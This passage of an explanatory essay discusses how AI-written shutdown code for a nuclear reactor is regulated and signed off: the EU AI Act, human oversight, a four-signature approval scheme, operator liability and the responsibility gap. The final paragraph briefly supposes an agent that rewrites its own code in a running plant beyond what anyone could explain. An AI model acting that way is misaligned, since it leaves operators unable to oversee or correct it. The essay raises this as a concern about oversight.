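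The European Union's AI Act is binding law. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic records and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

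A neural network that decided when to shut down the reactor would very probably fall under the Act, but the ten lines probably would not. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. A lawyer could argue that a language model helped define the rules in AI-written code. But people set the pressure shutdown's two-vote rule in the specification, and the model only expressed it in code. The argument would be stronger if someone had asked the model to choose the rule.

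The Act's human oversight requirement is hard to apply to a reactor that can burst in 16 seconds. Under the Act, a person must be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. For an AI system that performs the shutdown function, halting must mean stopping the reactor, because switching off only the AI would leave the plant unprotected.

| Document | Force | Frozen, AI-written code | AI in operation |
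|---|---|---|---|
| The three regulators' paper | Principles only | By implication, as the output of a design tool | Yes |
| The American gap study and follow-up | Research and plans for guidance | Unclear | Yes |
| The OECD exercise | Recommendations | No | Yes, for monitoring |
| The EU AI Act | Law | Probably not | Yes |

AI-written code is still regulated. The safety standards IEC 60880 and IEC 61508 apply to the shutdown program because of what it does, so a company could not avoid them by pointing out that a model wrote the code.

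### Who signs, and what the signature asserts

Several people have to sign before the shutdown program goes into the plant. Titles differ between countries, but a sensible division for the invented reactor would be:

| Who signs | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the specification | These rules protect the reactor in every case the team could identify, including failed and frozen sensors |
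| The reviewer | I worked through the critical cases and can explain every line |
| The independent assessor | The proof, tests and records concern the installed program, and the evidence for the whole function supports 1 failure in 1,000 demands |
| The manager responsible for the plant | The plant will use the program only within the stated limits, and any change cancels this approval |

Nobody asserts that the program has no faults, because nobody could know that, and nobody has to explain how the model arrived at the code. The regulator's permission does not replace these signatures, because the company that runs the plant remains responsible for its safety.

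Dividing the work like this makes failures traceable. If the program contains `votes > 2`, the reviewer and the assessor missed something they had vouched for. If three sensors froze and the specification had no rule for it, the engineer who signed the specification has to explain why. If somebody installed an unapproved update, the manager has to explain how that happened. Without separate signatures, each of them could say that the model had written the code and somebody else had checked it.

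The law is simpler when it comes to compensating the public. Under treaties dating from the 1960s, many countries hold the operator of a nuclear plant liable for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, and generally protect its suppliers from such claims. The United States reaches a similar result through different legal rules. People who lost their homes in an accident caused by faulty code would not have to prove who or what wrote it. The operator could try to recover money from the AI model's supplier, but usually only if their contract allowed it, and few suppliers would likely accept that risk for a reactor.

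Professional rules are harder to apply. In the United States, licensed engineers may generally put their seal only on work they did or directed, because a seal on a stranger's finished drawings could hide the fact that no engineer was in charge. An engineer who wrote the specification, had a model produce the code and then checked every line has a good claim to have directed the work, but one who received 5,000 finished lines and sealed them three days later does not, whether a model or a contractor wrote them.

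### Can anyone answer for code that nobody on the team wrote?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. His argument is strong for an agent that controls a live plant but much weaker for frozen code. Engineers can work out what frozen code will do before they install it, so they are responsible for the failure if they choose not to.

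People have also long taken responsibility for code they didn't write. At Darlington, analysts who had not written the shutdown programs worked out what the programs did, and the regulator relied on that work. Old plants run software whose authors have retired or died, and somebody still signs for it each time the plant restarts. Responsibility for code can't depend on having written it, because then nobody could take responsibility for these plants.

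Accident investigators lose a source of evidence when code has no human author, though. They can ask a programmer what he thought "at least two" meant, learn that he had misunderstood a training course, and look for the same mistake in the work of everyone who attended it. With a model, the closest they can get is to rerun the recorded prompts, if the same version still exists, and see how often the fault recurs, which may tell them where else to look.

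An approver who answers for the code must be able to explain what it does in each critical case, show the evidence for relying on it, and refuse to approve it. The ability to refuse is easy to overlook. If the plant loses a million dollars for each day of delay and the approver's manager has already announced the restart date, the signature reflects little besides that pressure. The approver needs the right to stop the installation without asking the people who pay for the delay.

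A competent engineer can have all three abilities for ten lines of AI-written code. No single person can explain every case in 100,000 lines, so several people have to sign for parts small enough to understand, and someone has to sign for how the parts work together. If an agent rewrites its own code in a running plant, even a large team could not explain next week's program. Engineers could honestly sign only for the limits around the agent, stating that the reactor stays safe whatever the agent does.
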